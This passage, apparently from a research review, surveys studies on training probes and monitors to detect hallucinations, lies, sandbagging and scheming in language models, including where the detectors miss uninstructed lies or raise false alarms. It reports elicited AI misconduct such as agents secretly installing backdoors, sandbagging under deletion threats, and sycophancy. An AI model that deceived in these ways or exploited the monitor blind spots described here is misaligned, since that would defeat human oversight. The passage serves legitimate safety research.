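| Training errors | Test errors | News | Conversation | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Natural | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Inserted | Natural | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
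| Natural | Inserted | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Inserted | Inserted | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| None (tuned coin) | Natural | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

The scores on natural errors matter most for a monitor in use, and training on inserted errors lowered them by between 0.09 and 0.19. On the restaurant data, the probe trained on inserted errors did no better than chance on natural errors, though it was almost perfect on inserted ones. On the conversation data, it beat chance by 0.04, but the test set had only about 185 responses.

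The news probe was clearly useful, scoring 0.23 above chance and beating a professional annotator, who scored 0.55 on the same task. The full news set had 1,778 summaries with inserted errors, against 4,684 with natural errors, so some of the 0.09 gap may come from the amount of data. In the other two tasks, the training sets were the same size.

A much simpler baseline, the average log-probability that Llama gives to the tokens of its response, did about as well as the probes trained on inserted errors. It needs labels only to set a threshold, and scored 0.64 on news, 0.81 on conversations and 0.72 on restaurants. One possible explanation is that those probes mostly learned to measure surprise, but others fit as well.

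F1 scores in the same column can't be compared directly, because the test sets have different shares of bad responses. Flagging every response scores 0.67 on the inserted errors, but on the natural ones it would score about 0.44 for news, 0.82 for conversations and 0.70 for restaurants. The naturally trained conversation probe beats this baseline by 0.23 on inserted errors, where it scores 0.90, but by only 0.12 on natural errors, where it scores 0.94.

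Transfer was also lopsided in two of the tasks: probes trained on natural errors did well on inserted ones, but probes trained on inserted errors did not do well on natural ones. For restaurants, the likely reason is the size of the errors. The program changed half of the attributes on average, so a bad description contradicted its list in several places, whereas Llama's mistake might be one stray detail. A probe that can detect one stray detail should also detect errors in half the attributes, but training a probe on large mismatches wouldn't necessarily make it sensitive to small ones.

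The result reversed on news, where the probe trained on Llama's errors had an F1 of 0.17. Half of the test summaries had been edited to contain errors, and the probe caught only about one in ten of these, assuming that at least half of its flags were right. CH-Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause is a difference between their annotation instructions and those used for BUMP. A badly placed threshold could also be responsible, since errors were rarer in Llama's summaries than in the edited set, which may have made the probe too cautious. The study measures F1 and not AUROC, so the result doesn't show whether the probe ranked the summaries badly or just scored them all too low.

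The experiment shows that inserted errors of these kinds make poor training data, but it doesn't show that the cause is who wrote the text. Switching the training set from natural to inserted errors changes the writer from Llama to a person, but it also changes the size and type of the errors and the labelling process. Separating these effects would require editing Llama's actual mistakes into human summaries, or inserting an editor's mistakes into Llama's summaries.

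One further result suggests that the author isn't the main factor. CH-Wang and colleagues also trained probes on natural errors from one or two of the tasks and tested them on another. All of the text was Llama's own:

| Training data | News | Conversation | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's errors in the same task | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Llama's errors in other tasks | 0.65–0.68 | 0.81–0.84 | 0.06–0.71 |
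| Inserted errors in the same task | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

The first two rows use smaller training sets than before, all of equal size. Even so, the other two rows are strikingly close. Training on Llama's own text from the wrong task worked no better than training on edited human text from the right one. The 0.06 comes from a probe trained on news summaries and tested on restaurant descriptions.

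Probes on the two other sizes of Llama 2 detected the mistakes equally well, although neither model had written any of the text. This also gives little support to the idea that a probe detects a model's choice to make a mistake. Surprise may still matter, because related models probably assign low probabilities to similar tokens.

### Lie detectors on other people's lies

Hollinsworth and colleagues varied the source of the text more directly, in a setting where the detector influences how a model is trained:

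1. They train a linear probe to tell truthful answers from deceptive ones. It reads the activations in the model's middle layer at the last token of the answer.
2. The probe scores a truthful and a deceptive answer to each of about 50,000 further prompts. Flagged answers go to an expensive reviewer who prefers the truth, and the rest go to a cheap reviewer who prefers a lie that has escaped detection. A program simulates both.
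3. The reviewers' preferences train a reward model, which then guides the fine-tuning of the language model.

With the chosen rewards, an undetected lie is preferred to a truthful answer 73% of the time, and a flagged lie 12% of the time. Missed lies therefore teach the model to lie, and false alarms waste the expensive reviewer's time.

The prompts come from the DolusChat dataset. Each gives an AI assistant some awkward facts and a question about them. In one, new irrigation units have improved efficiency by 10% instead of the promised 40%, and a finance officer asks how well they work. For each question, the dataset includes a truthful answer and a deceptive one, written in advance by people or leading commercial models.

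Hollinsworth and colleagues sampled from Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B to get answers in the models' own words. For most of the lies, they added a line to the system prompt such as "Please be deceptive in your response." GPT-4o-mini then judged each answer against the original prompt, without the added line. The researchers discarded refusals, unfinished answers and ambiguous ones, and tried again up to ten times until they had one truthful and one deceptive answer. This worked for about 90% of prompts.

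So the lies are mostly elicited text, and a judge selected them. The probe also reads them without the added line, so the activations differ from those Llama had when it wrote them. The experiment can show whether Llama's wording affects a probe, but not whether choosing a lie differs from reproducing one.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tried all four combinations of detector data and fine-tuning data. The table compares the detectors' false positive rates on truthful answers.

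| Detector's training answers | Fine-tuning answers | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-written | Pre-written | Lowest | Lowest |
| Pre-written | Llama's own | Highest, over half at high true positive rates | Highest |
| Llama's own | Pre-written | In between | Close to the highest |
| Llama's own | Llama's own | In between | Close to the lowest, up to a true positive rate of 90% |

The rows with Llama's own fine-tuning answers are the closest to deployment, and in those rows a detector trained on pre-written answers did worse at both sizes. The comparison holds the true positive rate on the fine-tuning data fixed, so a badly placed threshold can't explain the result. A detector that flags over half of the truthful answers at that rate must be failing to separate them from deceptive ones.

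This is the clearest evidence for the view, but other parts of the same experiment count against it. Training and testing on pre-written text gave the fewest false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues think that answers from leading models are shorter and contain fewer failures to follow instructions, which gives the detector a cleaner signal. And at 70B, a detector trained on Llama's own answers did badly on pre-written ones. Detectors did worse when the training and test text came from different sources, whichever source was used for training, so Llama's own text doesn't make detectors better in general.

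The detectors also differed in how their activations were scaled. For pre-written DolusChat answers, Hollinsworth and colleagues rescaled each activation feature separately. For Llama's own answers, they used a single scale for the whole set, which they consider safer when training and test data differ. The worst result on unfamiliar text therefore came from the detector with the less suitable scaling. Scaling can't fully explain the failures, though, because the detector with the safer scaling also failed on unfamiliar text.

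The effect on the final models was smaller than one would expect from the false alarms. At 70B, the four combinations differed mostly within noise in the share of undetected lies after fine-tuning. At 8B, the fine-tuned models lied less when their fine-tuning answers were pre-written, whichever detector had screened them. The small effect makes sense if a false alarm only sends a truthful answer to a reviewer who approves of it. With a deployed monitor that blocks answers, no reviewer would correct the false alarm.

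Fine-tuning on pre-written answers may also reduce the mismatch between the model's text and the detector's training text. The language model trains directly on the preferred answers before the reward model is used, so it learns to write more like the text the detector was trained on. Few developers would choose a model's style to suit its monitor, but this effect helps explain why pre-written text did so well here.

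### False alarms from a change of dataset

Detectors can fail just as badly when none of the text comes from the monitored model. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on two other sets of pre-written statements and tested the detectors on the pre-written DolusChat answers. One set consisted of ready-made true and false statements from MASK, rather than model responses. The other was a list of 612 simple facts and falsehoods, such as the claim that the daisy is the largest flower.

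In a summary for their organisation, FAR.AI, Hollinsworth and colleagues give the share of truthful answers that each detector flagged when it caught 90% of the lies:

| Detector's training data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43–67% |
| Simple facts | 14% | not given |

The final models told about as many undetected lies as with the DolusChat detector, so the problem was again false alarms. But a detector that flags half of all truthful answers saves very little work. The summary recommends matching the detector's training data to the data on which it will run, as the most important single choice. Developers following this advice should train a monitor on the model's own text, because the monitor will run on that text, and should match the topics and types of lie it will encounter for the same reason.

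Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and therefore its activations, but Hollinsworth and colleagues had trained and applied the detector only on the original model's activations. When they repeated the measurement with a probe trained and tested on the fine-tuned model's activations, the rate of undetected lies was the same within error at both 8B and 70B. Their fine-tuning kept each model fairly close to its starting point, so this result may not hold for longer training.

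### Lies without an instruction

Some of the lies in Llama's own answers came without any instruction to deceive. They are the nearest thing in either experiment to what a monitor is supposed to catch. The test data had 271 of them among 2,979 lies from the 8B model, and 122 among 2,928 from the 70B model. (Another appendix of the paper puts the share at 27% to 29% of deceptive answers, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

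For each of these lies, Hollinsworth and colleagues checked whether the detector scored the lie higher than the truthful answer to the same prompt, which would happen half the time by chance.

| Detector's training answers | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Llama's own | 0.61 | 0.72 |

The same measure was between 0.90 and 1.00 for lies told on instruction. At the threshold used in practice, the detector flagged 9% of the uninstructed lies from the 8B model and 2% of those from the 70B model.

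Both detectors were therefore nearly useless on these lies, although one had been trained on the model's own words. Most of the lies it was trained on were instructed, and instructed lies can be theatrical. In one, the model adds stage directions for a nervous smile and nervous laughter. The uninstructed lies work by omission, euphemism or selective emphasis. Checkervarty cites a finding by Kirch and colleagues that how training data is generated matters most for behaviours defined by intent rather than surface form, and these lies seem to be an example.

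Hollinsworth and colleagues don't take the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because some of the answers counted as lies are barely deceptive. In one, a logistics system tells a priest that shipments with hidden explosives got past its checks, in nearly the same words as the truthful answer. The detector scored the two answers within 0.01 of each other. If GPT-4o-mini labeled many honest answers as deceptive, even a perfect detector would score close to 0.5 overall.

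But bad labels can't easily explain why one detector did better than the other, since both scored the same pairs. At 70B the gap is 0.19, about three times its standard error if the pairs are independent. At 8B it is 0.07, which could be chance. The scaling of the activations also differed here, so the training text may not explain the whole gap.

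## The view that text from elsewhere is good enough

A lie detector trained on Llama's own answers still missed nearly all of the lies that Llama told without being instructed to. If training on a model's own text doesn't guarantee a monitor that works, a developer may not lose much by using text from elsewhere.

Text from elsewhere is easier to get. There is no limit on the number of examples, and they can include behaviour that the monitored model has never shown.

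### When a shared direction is enough

The case for such text rests on the idea that a model represents falsehood, or deception, in much the same way whoever wrote the words. Suppose good training text has the average activation g, and an error adds a fixed vector d to it. In deployment the topics and phrasing differ, so good text averages g′ instead, but an error still adds d. The average scores of a probe with weights w, before σ turns them into probabilities, are then

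training: w·g + b for good text, w·g + w·d + b for bad text

deployment: w·g′ + b for good text, w·g′ + w·d + b for bad text

Every score moves by the same amount, w·(g′ − g). If the spread around the averages stays the same, the AUROC does not change and only the threshold is wrong. A developer can reset the threshold without any bad examples, because the false positive rate depends only on good text and nearly all traffic is good.

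Subtler errors are a bigger problem. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation τ around each average, then AUROC = Φ(w·d / (τ√2)), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. A gap of 2.5 standard deviations between good and bad text gives an AUROC of 0.96. If errors in deployment raise the score by only half as much, AUROC falls to 0.81, and changing the threshold can't raise it.

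*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for both effects. It repeats an experiment by Azaria and Mitchell, using a probe, a small neural network, that reads the activations of OPT-6.7b, an early open model. The probe was trained on statements that came mostly from templates, such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 1" and a false version with 34. It then judged 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7b. At the last layer, its AUROC was 0.77 but its accuracy was only 64%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.89 increased accuracy to 73%.

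Accuracy at the same layer was also 64% on template statements about topics left out of training, so it was no lower on OPT's own sentences. At layer 20, the best layer for the templates, accuracy fell from 71% on the templates to 60% on OPT's sentences.

Servedio and colleagues also tested whether training on inserted errors only teaches a probe to detect surprising tokens, and found that the probe had learned more than that. They wrote new false statements to which the model assigned about the same probability as the true ones. At the best layer of Llama 2, a probe trained on the original, cruder falsehoods classified 74% of the new statements correctly, compared with 83% of the old ones. Training on the plausible falsehoods raised accuracy on the new statements only to 77%, and at the other four layers it was no better than training on the crude ones.

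However, the probes did badly on a third set, the models' own answers to trivia questions. Average accuracy was between 55% and 59%, compared with about 50% for guessing, even though these probes had trained on the same kind of answers. The set included only questions that the model got right about half the time. If a model switches between two answers, its activations may hold little information about which one is true, and changing the probe's training text can't add that information.

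### Training on another model's mistakes

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, tested directly whether one model's errors can train a monitor for another. They looked for made-up names, dates, figures and citations in long answers by five open models: two sizes of Llama, plus Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. The labels came from an automated process:

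1. Each model answers thousands of factual prompts about subjects such as medicine, famous people and landmark court cases. Every prompt ends with a request for as many specific details as possible.
2. Claude 4 Sonnet picks out each name, date, figure or citation and searches the web for it. It labels the item as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. Items with either of the last two labels count as hallucinated.
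3. A program discards any item that doesn't match the answer word for word, because Claude occasionally labelled passages that weren't there.

A person who checked 50 items agreed with the labels on 84% of them, but with so few items, the true rate could be between about 71% and 92%. For a second check, Obeso and colleagues had a language model rephrase Wikipedia passages and insert 904 errors. The labelling process caught 729 of them (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. This check has the weakness under discussion because it tests a detector on inserted errors. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that real hallucinations are probably harder to verify.

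The simpler of their two probes is linear and reads one layer, 95% of the way through the model. The other adds LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to the layers below. Both give every token i a probability pᵢ of belonging to a hallucinated item. The training loss is

L = (1 − ω) · Σᵢ cᵢ · BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω · Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ over the tokens i in s)

where BCE(y, p) = −y·log p − (1 − y)·log(1 − p), y is 1 for hallucinated and 0 otherwise, and s runs over the labelled items. The weight cᵢ is 10 inside an item and 1 elsewhere.

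The first sum requires a correct verdict on every token, which is too strict for a phrase like "born in 2002", where perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. The second sum requires just one high score somewhere in a hallucinated item, and low scores throughout a supported one. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe starts with plenty of feedback and later concentrates on the most informative token. The weights also limit the damage from errors that Claude missed. These errors count as ordinary text, so the probe receives only a tenth of the usual penalty for flagging them.

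On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 and the LoRA probe 0.90. The best baseline, which has the model write the continuation several times and measures how much the meaning varies, reached 0.71. At a false positive rate of 10%, the LoRA probe found only 72% of the hallucinated items, and Obeso and colleagues don't consider it reliable enough for production.

These probes had already trained mostly on other models' text. Obeso and colleagues pooled about 25,000 answers from all five models, of which 9,000 came from Llama-3.3-70B itself. Separate experiments varied the source of the text:

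| Difference between training and test | Effect on AUROC |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B wrote the training text for a probe on Mistral | Within 0.02 of training on Mistral's text |
| Another model wrote the test text | Typically within 0.02–0.04 of the score on the probe's own model |
| Short answers in training, long ones in the test, all by Llama-3.1-8B | About 0.10 lower |
| Long answers in training, short ones in the test, all by Llama-3.1-8B | Less than 0.05 lower |

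The first row is closest to the decision a developer faces, and its result favours text from elsewhere. In the second row, each probe was trained on its own model's answers and then applied to another model's. Probes on larger models did better, and every probe did better on text written by smaller models.

Training on answers of the wrong length hurt performance about five times as much as training on answers by the wrong author. Adding more short answers didn't close the gap, even though Llama had written all of them. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the length tests used linear probes and the test in the second row used LoRA. The short answers were also unusually clear-cut, because Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model got either right all five times or wrong all five times.

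The main limit on this result is how similar the training and test texts were. All five models answered the same kinds of prompts with the same request for detail, and all their mistakes were natural. An invented court date in a Llama answer is much more like an invented court date in a Mistral answer than like a number that an editor has changed in a journalist's summary. CH-Wang and colleagues found losses of 0.09 to 0.19 in F1 from training on inserted errors. F1 and AUROC losses aren't on the same scale, but the two results don't really conflict. Together they are evidence for training on another model's mistakes and against relying on edited references.

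The shared labelling process may also make transfer look better than it is. If Claude tends to mark obscure but true facts as lacking information, a probe trained on Llama's text could learn to flag obscure facts. This would also raise its score on Mistral's text, because the same Claude process labelled both. The human check suggests that most labels are right, but it is too small to rule out this problem.

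Other work shows that a monitor can use activations from a different model than the one it monitors. Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, report that their probes also work on the output of models not represented in the training data, with smaller open models processing the text. This would let someone monitor a closed model without access to its activations.

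Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, even found cases in which hallucinations were easier to detect from the activations of an outside model than from those of the model that wrote the text. They trained classifiers to find the token where a hallucination begins and measured the area under the precision-recall curve. On text written by Mistral, guessing scores 0.005. The best classifier trained on Mistral's own activations scored 0.221, and the best one trained on activations from the much smaller SmolLM2 scored 0.242. However, Mistral's activations gave better results with the two simplest classifiers. The whole comparison also depends on 57 tokens and one training run.

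This is good evidence that much of the information about an error is in the text, where any capable model can detect it. It is weaker evidence about training data, because in Gupta and Buscaldi's comparison Mistral wrote both the training and the test text, and only the model reading the text changed.

### Inserted errors and real reviewers

*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a study of false statements in reviews of scientific papers, provides evidence that inserted errors can teach a monitor to find natural ones. A review might give the wrong threshold for an algorithm, or describe a method as minimising a quantity that it maximises. To make training examples, a language model rewrites one sentence of a human review to introduce one of many detailed error types. A check then discards rewrites that left the meaning unchanged.

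Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned language models to detect the errors, using passages from the reviewed paper as evidence. They trained the models on reviews from the ICLR conference and tested them on real reviews from another conference, NeurIPS. Two experts had checked 1,161 of the NeurIPS reviews against the papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found false statements in 20.

| Detector | Real errors found, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 |
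|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained on inserted errors | 20 | 252 (22.1%) |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 19 | 337 (29.5%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on inserted errors | 16 | 264 (23.1%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 14 | 388 (34.0%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | 20 | 376 (33.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7, untrained | 17 | 3 (0.3%) |

Finding all 20 is weak evidence because the sample is so small. A detector that catches 83% of such errors would still find all 20 about one time in 40, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 100%. Claude found 17, which gives an overlapping interval of about 62% to 97%. The increase from 19 to 20 after training is a difference of only one review.

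The false alarms are better evidence because there are over a thousand good reviews. Training cut false alarms by a quarter for the larger Qwen model and by almost a third for the smaller one, and the models found no fewer errors. They learned something from the inserted errors that helped them judge real reviews.

Even so, the trained Qwen3-32B flagged 272 reviews to find 20 errors, so only 7% of its alarms were real, compared with 17 of Claude's 20. A developer with access to a capable general-purpose model might get more from prompting it than from any training set, though this would mean three missed errors and a higher computing bill.

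False alarms were also more common on real reviews than on the synthetic test. When Lin and colleagues tested the same detector on NeurIPS reviews with inserted errors, its accuracy and recall imply a false positive rate of about 13%, compared with 22% on real reviews. One possible reason is that the synthetic set contains unusually good reviews. To avoid reviews that already had mistakes, Lin and colleagues kept only those that agreed with the summary written for the conference's decision. Real reviewers also repeat exaggerated claims from the paper they are reviewing, and the detector sometimes flags these as the reviewer's errors.

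The summarisation experiments changed both who wrote the text and the kind of error between training and use. This experiment changed only the errors, from inserted to natural, and people wrote the surrounding text in both cases. A detector can seemingly still work after that change. But the 20 real errors were made by human reviewers, so the result doesn't show that a detector trained on edited human reviews would work on reviews written by a language model.

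The choice of model used to insert errors mattered very little. Lin and colleagues trained on errors inserted by Qwen and tested on errors inserted by Mistral or Llama. F1 fell by at most 0.02 with Mistral's errors and rose slightly with Llama's. As with the hallucinated names and dates, one model's output was a good substitute for another's when both were produced by the same method.

### From simple deception to realistic settings

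The case for artificial training data is stronger for deception, because natural examples are so much rarer.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on two simple datasets. One contrasts instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other contains responses to short role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes on more realistic situations in which Llama-3.3-70B deceives, for example by hiding insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation.

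Their probe distinguished honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set so that it flagged 1% of ordinary chats, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. Thus a probe trained on easy, artificial examples worked on lies told in quite different circumstances, as one would expect if deception has a shared direction.

The 1% figure comes from chats that have nothing to do with deception, so it doesn't cover more likely sources of false alarms, such as an honest trader's report about a suspicious deal. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues themselves judge the performance insufficient as a robust defence against deception.

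These scores also seem hard to reconcile with the near-failure on uninstructed lies that Hollinsworth and colleagues reported for the same Llama model. The types of lie probably explain much of the difference. Hiding a trade from one's manager is a plain lie about a definite act, whereas many of the uninstructed lies were euphemisms or omissions. Researchers had also designed the test settings to bring out deception.

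Monitors that only read text can transfer in a similar way. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, wanted a monitor for AI agents that secretly pursue a harmful goal while doing their assigned work. They generated 2,000 synthetic transcripts, half of them with such behaviour, using two methods. In one, a single model wrote the entire transcript, including the results of the commands, and revised it until a second model rated it realistic. In the other, one model played the agent and another played the computer it was working on.

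The monitors were general-purpose models with a prompt asking for a suspicion score from 1 to 10. Storf and colleagues tried 15 prompts on each of three models and chose the combination that did best on the synthetic transcripts. The test consisted of 7,500 runs in which GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out real commands in isolated environments. In half of these, the agent had secret instructions to do something like install a backdoor, and a program confirmed that it had succeeded.

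The score was a partial AUROC, the average true positive rate over false positive rates from 0 to 20%. Guessing would score 0.1. The monitors chosen on the two synthetic sets scored 0.853 and 0.866. Storf and colleagues also tuned a monitor on 1,000 separate runs from the test environments, but it scored 0.81, so training data from the same source as the test gave no advantage.

However, this doesn't show that synthetic transcripts are as good as real ones for training in general. Choosing one of 45 combinations takes less than six bits of information from the data. Almost all of the monitor's ability to recognize backdoors and sabotage comes from the underlying model's earlier training, and the transcripts only help to pick a good prompt. Such a monitor has little room to pick up the quirks of artificial text or to benefit from real text.

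Heavier tuning gave the quirks more influence. When Storf and colleagues refined their best prompts, by hand or with automatic methods, test scores mostly stayed the same or fell. The prompt that ranked first on one of the synthetic sets did no better in the test than the median prompt. In a small trial, they also fine-tuned an open model, Kimi K2.6, on the 2,000 transcripts and found no significant gain over choosing a prompt.

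The test runs were also elicited with instructions. Storf and colleagues removed these instructions from the transcripts before giving them to the monitor, but an agent with a goal of its own might behave differently. They also excluded runs in which an agent was given a harmful task and failed to complete it, which were almost half of the runs with such a task. A deployed monitor would have to handle failed attempts too.

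### Confessing to someone else's mistakes

One experiment goes further and suggests that errors from other sources can be better training material than a model's own. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Chaurasia, Tan and Li studied a method for training a model to admit its mistakes. Each training dialogue has a factual question, an answer in the model's turn, and a question about whether that answer was a lie. The model learns to confess if the answer was wrong and to stand by it if it was right.

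They sampled GPT-4.1 ten times on each multiple-choice question and kept the questions it got right 40% to 80% of the time. The wrong answers used for on-policy training were ones GPT-4.1 had given, while those used for off-policy training were options it had never chosen. Each set had 1,188 examples, with the same questions and otherwise the same dialogue wording.

In one test, the researchers put a right or wrong answer in the model's turn and told the model to argue for it and conceal any mistake. They measured how much more often the model admitted to a mistake when the answer was wrong than when it was right. The difference was 48 percentage points after off-policy training and 5 after on-policy training, which was no better than without training. In another test, the model worked as a tutor with a hidden aim, such as getting the user's email address. Off-policy training was again much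 more effective at getting the model to reveal that aim.

The improvement came with a loss of accuracy. In a version with free-form answers, the off-policy model got 48% of new factual questions wrong and the on-policy model got 11% wrong, although the original GPT-4.1 had answered all of them correctly. Half of the training dialogues contain a wrong answer in the model's own turn, and off-policy training apparently taught the model to give more wrong answers.

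Chaurasia and colleagues looked for the reason but didn't find it. One idea was that a model can't learn to confess a mistake it believes, so they compared wrong answers that GPT-4.1 gave 13% of the time with ones it gave 65% of the time. The results were almost the same. An answer the model never gives may still be a special case, because the model can be sure it is wrong. The experiment can't separate the effect of that certainty from the effect of the answer coming from elsewhere.

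These results come from one model, mostly with a single training run, and the training changes the model itself instead of a separate monitor. They are most relevant to self-assessment, where the monitored model is also the monitor. An ordinary probe wouldn't reduce factual accuracy, because fitting w and b leaves the model's answers unchanged. It is less clear whether the benefit would carry over to a probe. Training on answers that the model would confidently classify as wrong would give the probe a clean contrast between true and false, but the probe would then have to find mistakes that the model would classify with less confidence.

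## The view that the range of behaviours matters more than who wrote the text

A monitor's training data covers only some kinds of misbehaviour, whoever writes it. On a third view, most failures come from the kinds that are missing. A monitor trained on examples of invented facts will miss a model that pretends to be bad at chess, even if the monitored model wrote every example. This would explain why Obeso and colleagues found that training on short answers hurt performance more than training on another model's answers, and why Hollinsworth and colleagues got so many false alarms after changing datasets.

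The argument for a shared direction can also be used to support this view. Suppose inventing a fact adds a vector d₁ to the activations, and feigning incompetence adds a different vector d₂. Training on invented facts gives a probe weights w for which w·d₁ is large, but whoever wrote the text, the probe only detects feigned incompetence if w·d₂ is large too. If d₂ is at right angles to w, the AUROC is 0.5. If d₂ points the opposite way, the probe ranks lies below honest answers.

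### Lies in the model's own words

Earlier lie detectors had failed on unfamiliar types of lie, possibly because their training lies were off-policy. To test that explanation, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, got open-weight models to lie in 12 settings and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. The settings included:

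- Factual lies. A model playing a family's publicist denies a criminal conviction that it confirms in a neutral conversation.
- Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. A prompt threatens the model with deletion if its chess rating passes 1,200, and the model picks a worse move.
- Unfaithful reasoning. A star marks the wrong option in a quiz. The model picks it and then defends the choice without mentioning the star.
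- Sycophancy. The model gives up a view it has stated because the user disagrees.
- Role-play. A model playing a drug company's press officer blames a recall on packaging, although its instructions mention possible contamination.

Labelling the examples took three steps:

1. Ask the model a question neutrally and record the answer as its belief.
2. Ask again under pressure. An answer that contradicts the recorded belief is a candidate lie.
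3. Give GPT-5 the transcript and the correct answer, and let it rule on the borderline cases.

About 25% of the labels changed in the last step, including 46% of those for self-sycophancy, in which a model favours a message because it seems to be its own. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 60% to 100% of examples, depending on the type of lie, but the annotator checked at most ten examples of each type.

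Hopkins and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma-3 models with LoRA adapters to read a transcript and answer a question such as "Did you lie?" with a single letter. They trained on half of the lie types and tested on the other half. AUROC on the trained types rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the new types it levelled off between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than prompting Gemma without fine-tuning. If scores were normally distributed, these AUROCs would mean that the average lie scored about 2.3 standard deviations above the average honest answer on the trained types, but only 0.7 to 1.0 above it on the new ones.

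Larger models often did better with just a prompt. Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99, which left so little room for improvement that fine-tuning it gave inconclusive results.

Transfer mostly depended on how similar two settings looked. A detector trained on one kind of sycophancy did reasonably well on other kinds, and one trained on models denying an ability with ASCII text also detected the chess lies. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play, and detectors trained on other types of lie rarely caught sandbagging.

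Combining more types of lie in training didn't improve the scores on new types either. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the view, because a wider range should have helped if range were all that mattered.

### Three explanations and a missing comparison

Hopkins and colleagues suggest three reasons for the failure. One is that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. In the quiz, one process might pick the starred option while another writes the justification without any information about the star. The model would then be inventing a reason rather than hiding the real one, and no amount of training could teach it to report the star. Consistent with this, models did better when asked whether another AI had lied than when asked about themselves.

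Some of the lies may also be reflexes. A model that isn't confident in its answer may change it after any objection, with no aim of misleading anyone. A detector trained on such cases would learn to recognise agreement instead of dishonesty.

The context may also change what the model believes. If the model believes the packaging defect is real while it plays the press officer, its answer isn't a lie, and training on that answer teaches the detector to recognise a change of context.

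The study rules out the idea that on-policy lies are enough to make a detector general. Hopkins and colleagues also added some off-policy data to see whether variety would help, but they don't report a detector trained on the same types of lie in someone else's words, so the study can't show that authorship makes no difference. Authorship would hardly matter if such a detector scored 0.72 on new types of lie, but it would matter a lot if the score were 0.55.

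They also acknowledge that full fine-tuning or longer training might transfer differently, and that methods based on activations might do better. All of their settings were artificial. Most of their on-policy data was elicited, and in some debates the system prompt told the model to lie.

### Verifying what a model believes

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false, so a lie detector's labels are only as reliable as the evidence about what the speaker believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) counts a model as believing something to the extent that treating it as a rational agent with that belief predicts what it does. This works fairly well for animals, because an observer knows roughly what they want and can infer their beliefs from their actions. But nobody is sure what a language model wants, if anything,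 and in an ordinary conversation it can only make statements. If two of those statements contradict each other, it isn't obvious which one reflects its belief.

Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a pressure prompt from MASK in which the President asks a secret service agent about a security breach. Gemini denied the breach, but it also described its own posture and steady gaze, as a novelist might. MASK's rules count this answer as dishonest, though Gemini may have taken the prompt as a request for fiction. In MASK scenarios, Gemini nearly always dropped the character when told to stop role-playing. It rarely did so after a more plausible prompt told it that it was Qwen, a different company's model, so that prompt may actually have changed its belief.

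Another of their examples comes from an early version of Liars' Bench, a benchmark by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025). The user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that a correct answer will help build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. The model is very unlikely to have wanted to deceive the user, since it disclosed what it was doing.

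Liars' Bench contains honest and deceptive answers from six scenarios, including lies induced by prompts and lies from models trained to tell them. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) summarise its main finding, which is that two well-known kinds of detector performed near chance in many settings. They also checked the labels in the bioweapon setting, using a model without the usual refusals. Its judgements differed from 13% of the labels on honest answers and 34% of those on lies. If every difference were a labelling error, even a perfect detector would get a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of only 0.77. Cooney and colleagues don't know how much any labelling errors affected the published results.

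They had a broader worry about model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in a known way. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available organisms and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

So Cooney and colleagues trained 13 organisms of their own, based on two Qwen models that write out their reasoning. One of them treats every user as a woman. It uses feminine forms when translating a user's sentence about going to the bakery into French, and explains why in its reasoning. If the user asks, it denies knowing their gender. Cooney and colleagues dropped training examples in which the reasoning showed no sign of the belief, and tested the organisms on new questions where the user's gender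 mattered only indirectly. The versions based on Qwen 3.6 acted on the belief 78% of the time.

For every model and organism, they trained three detectors:

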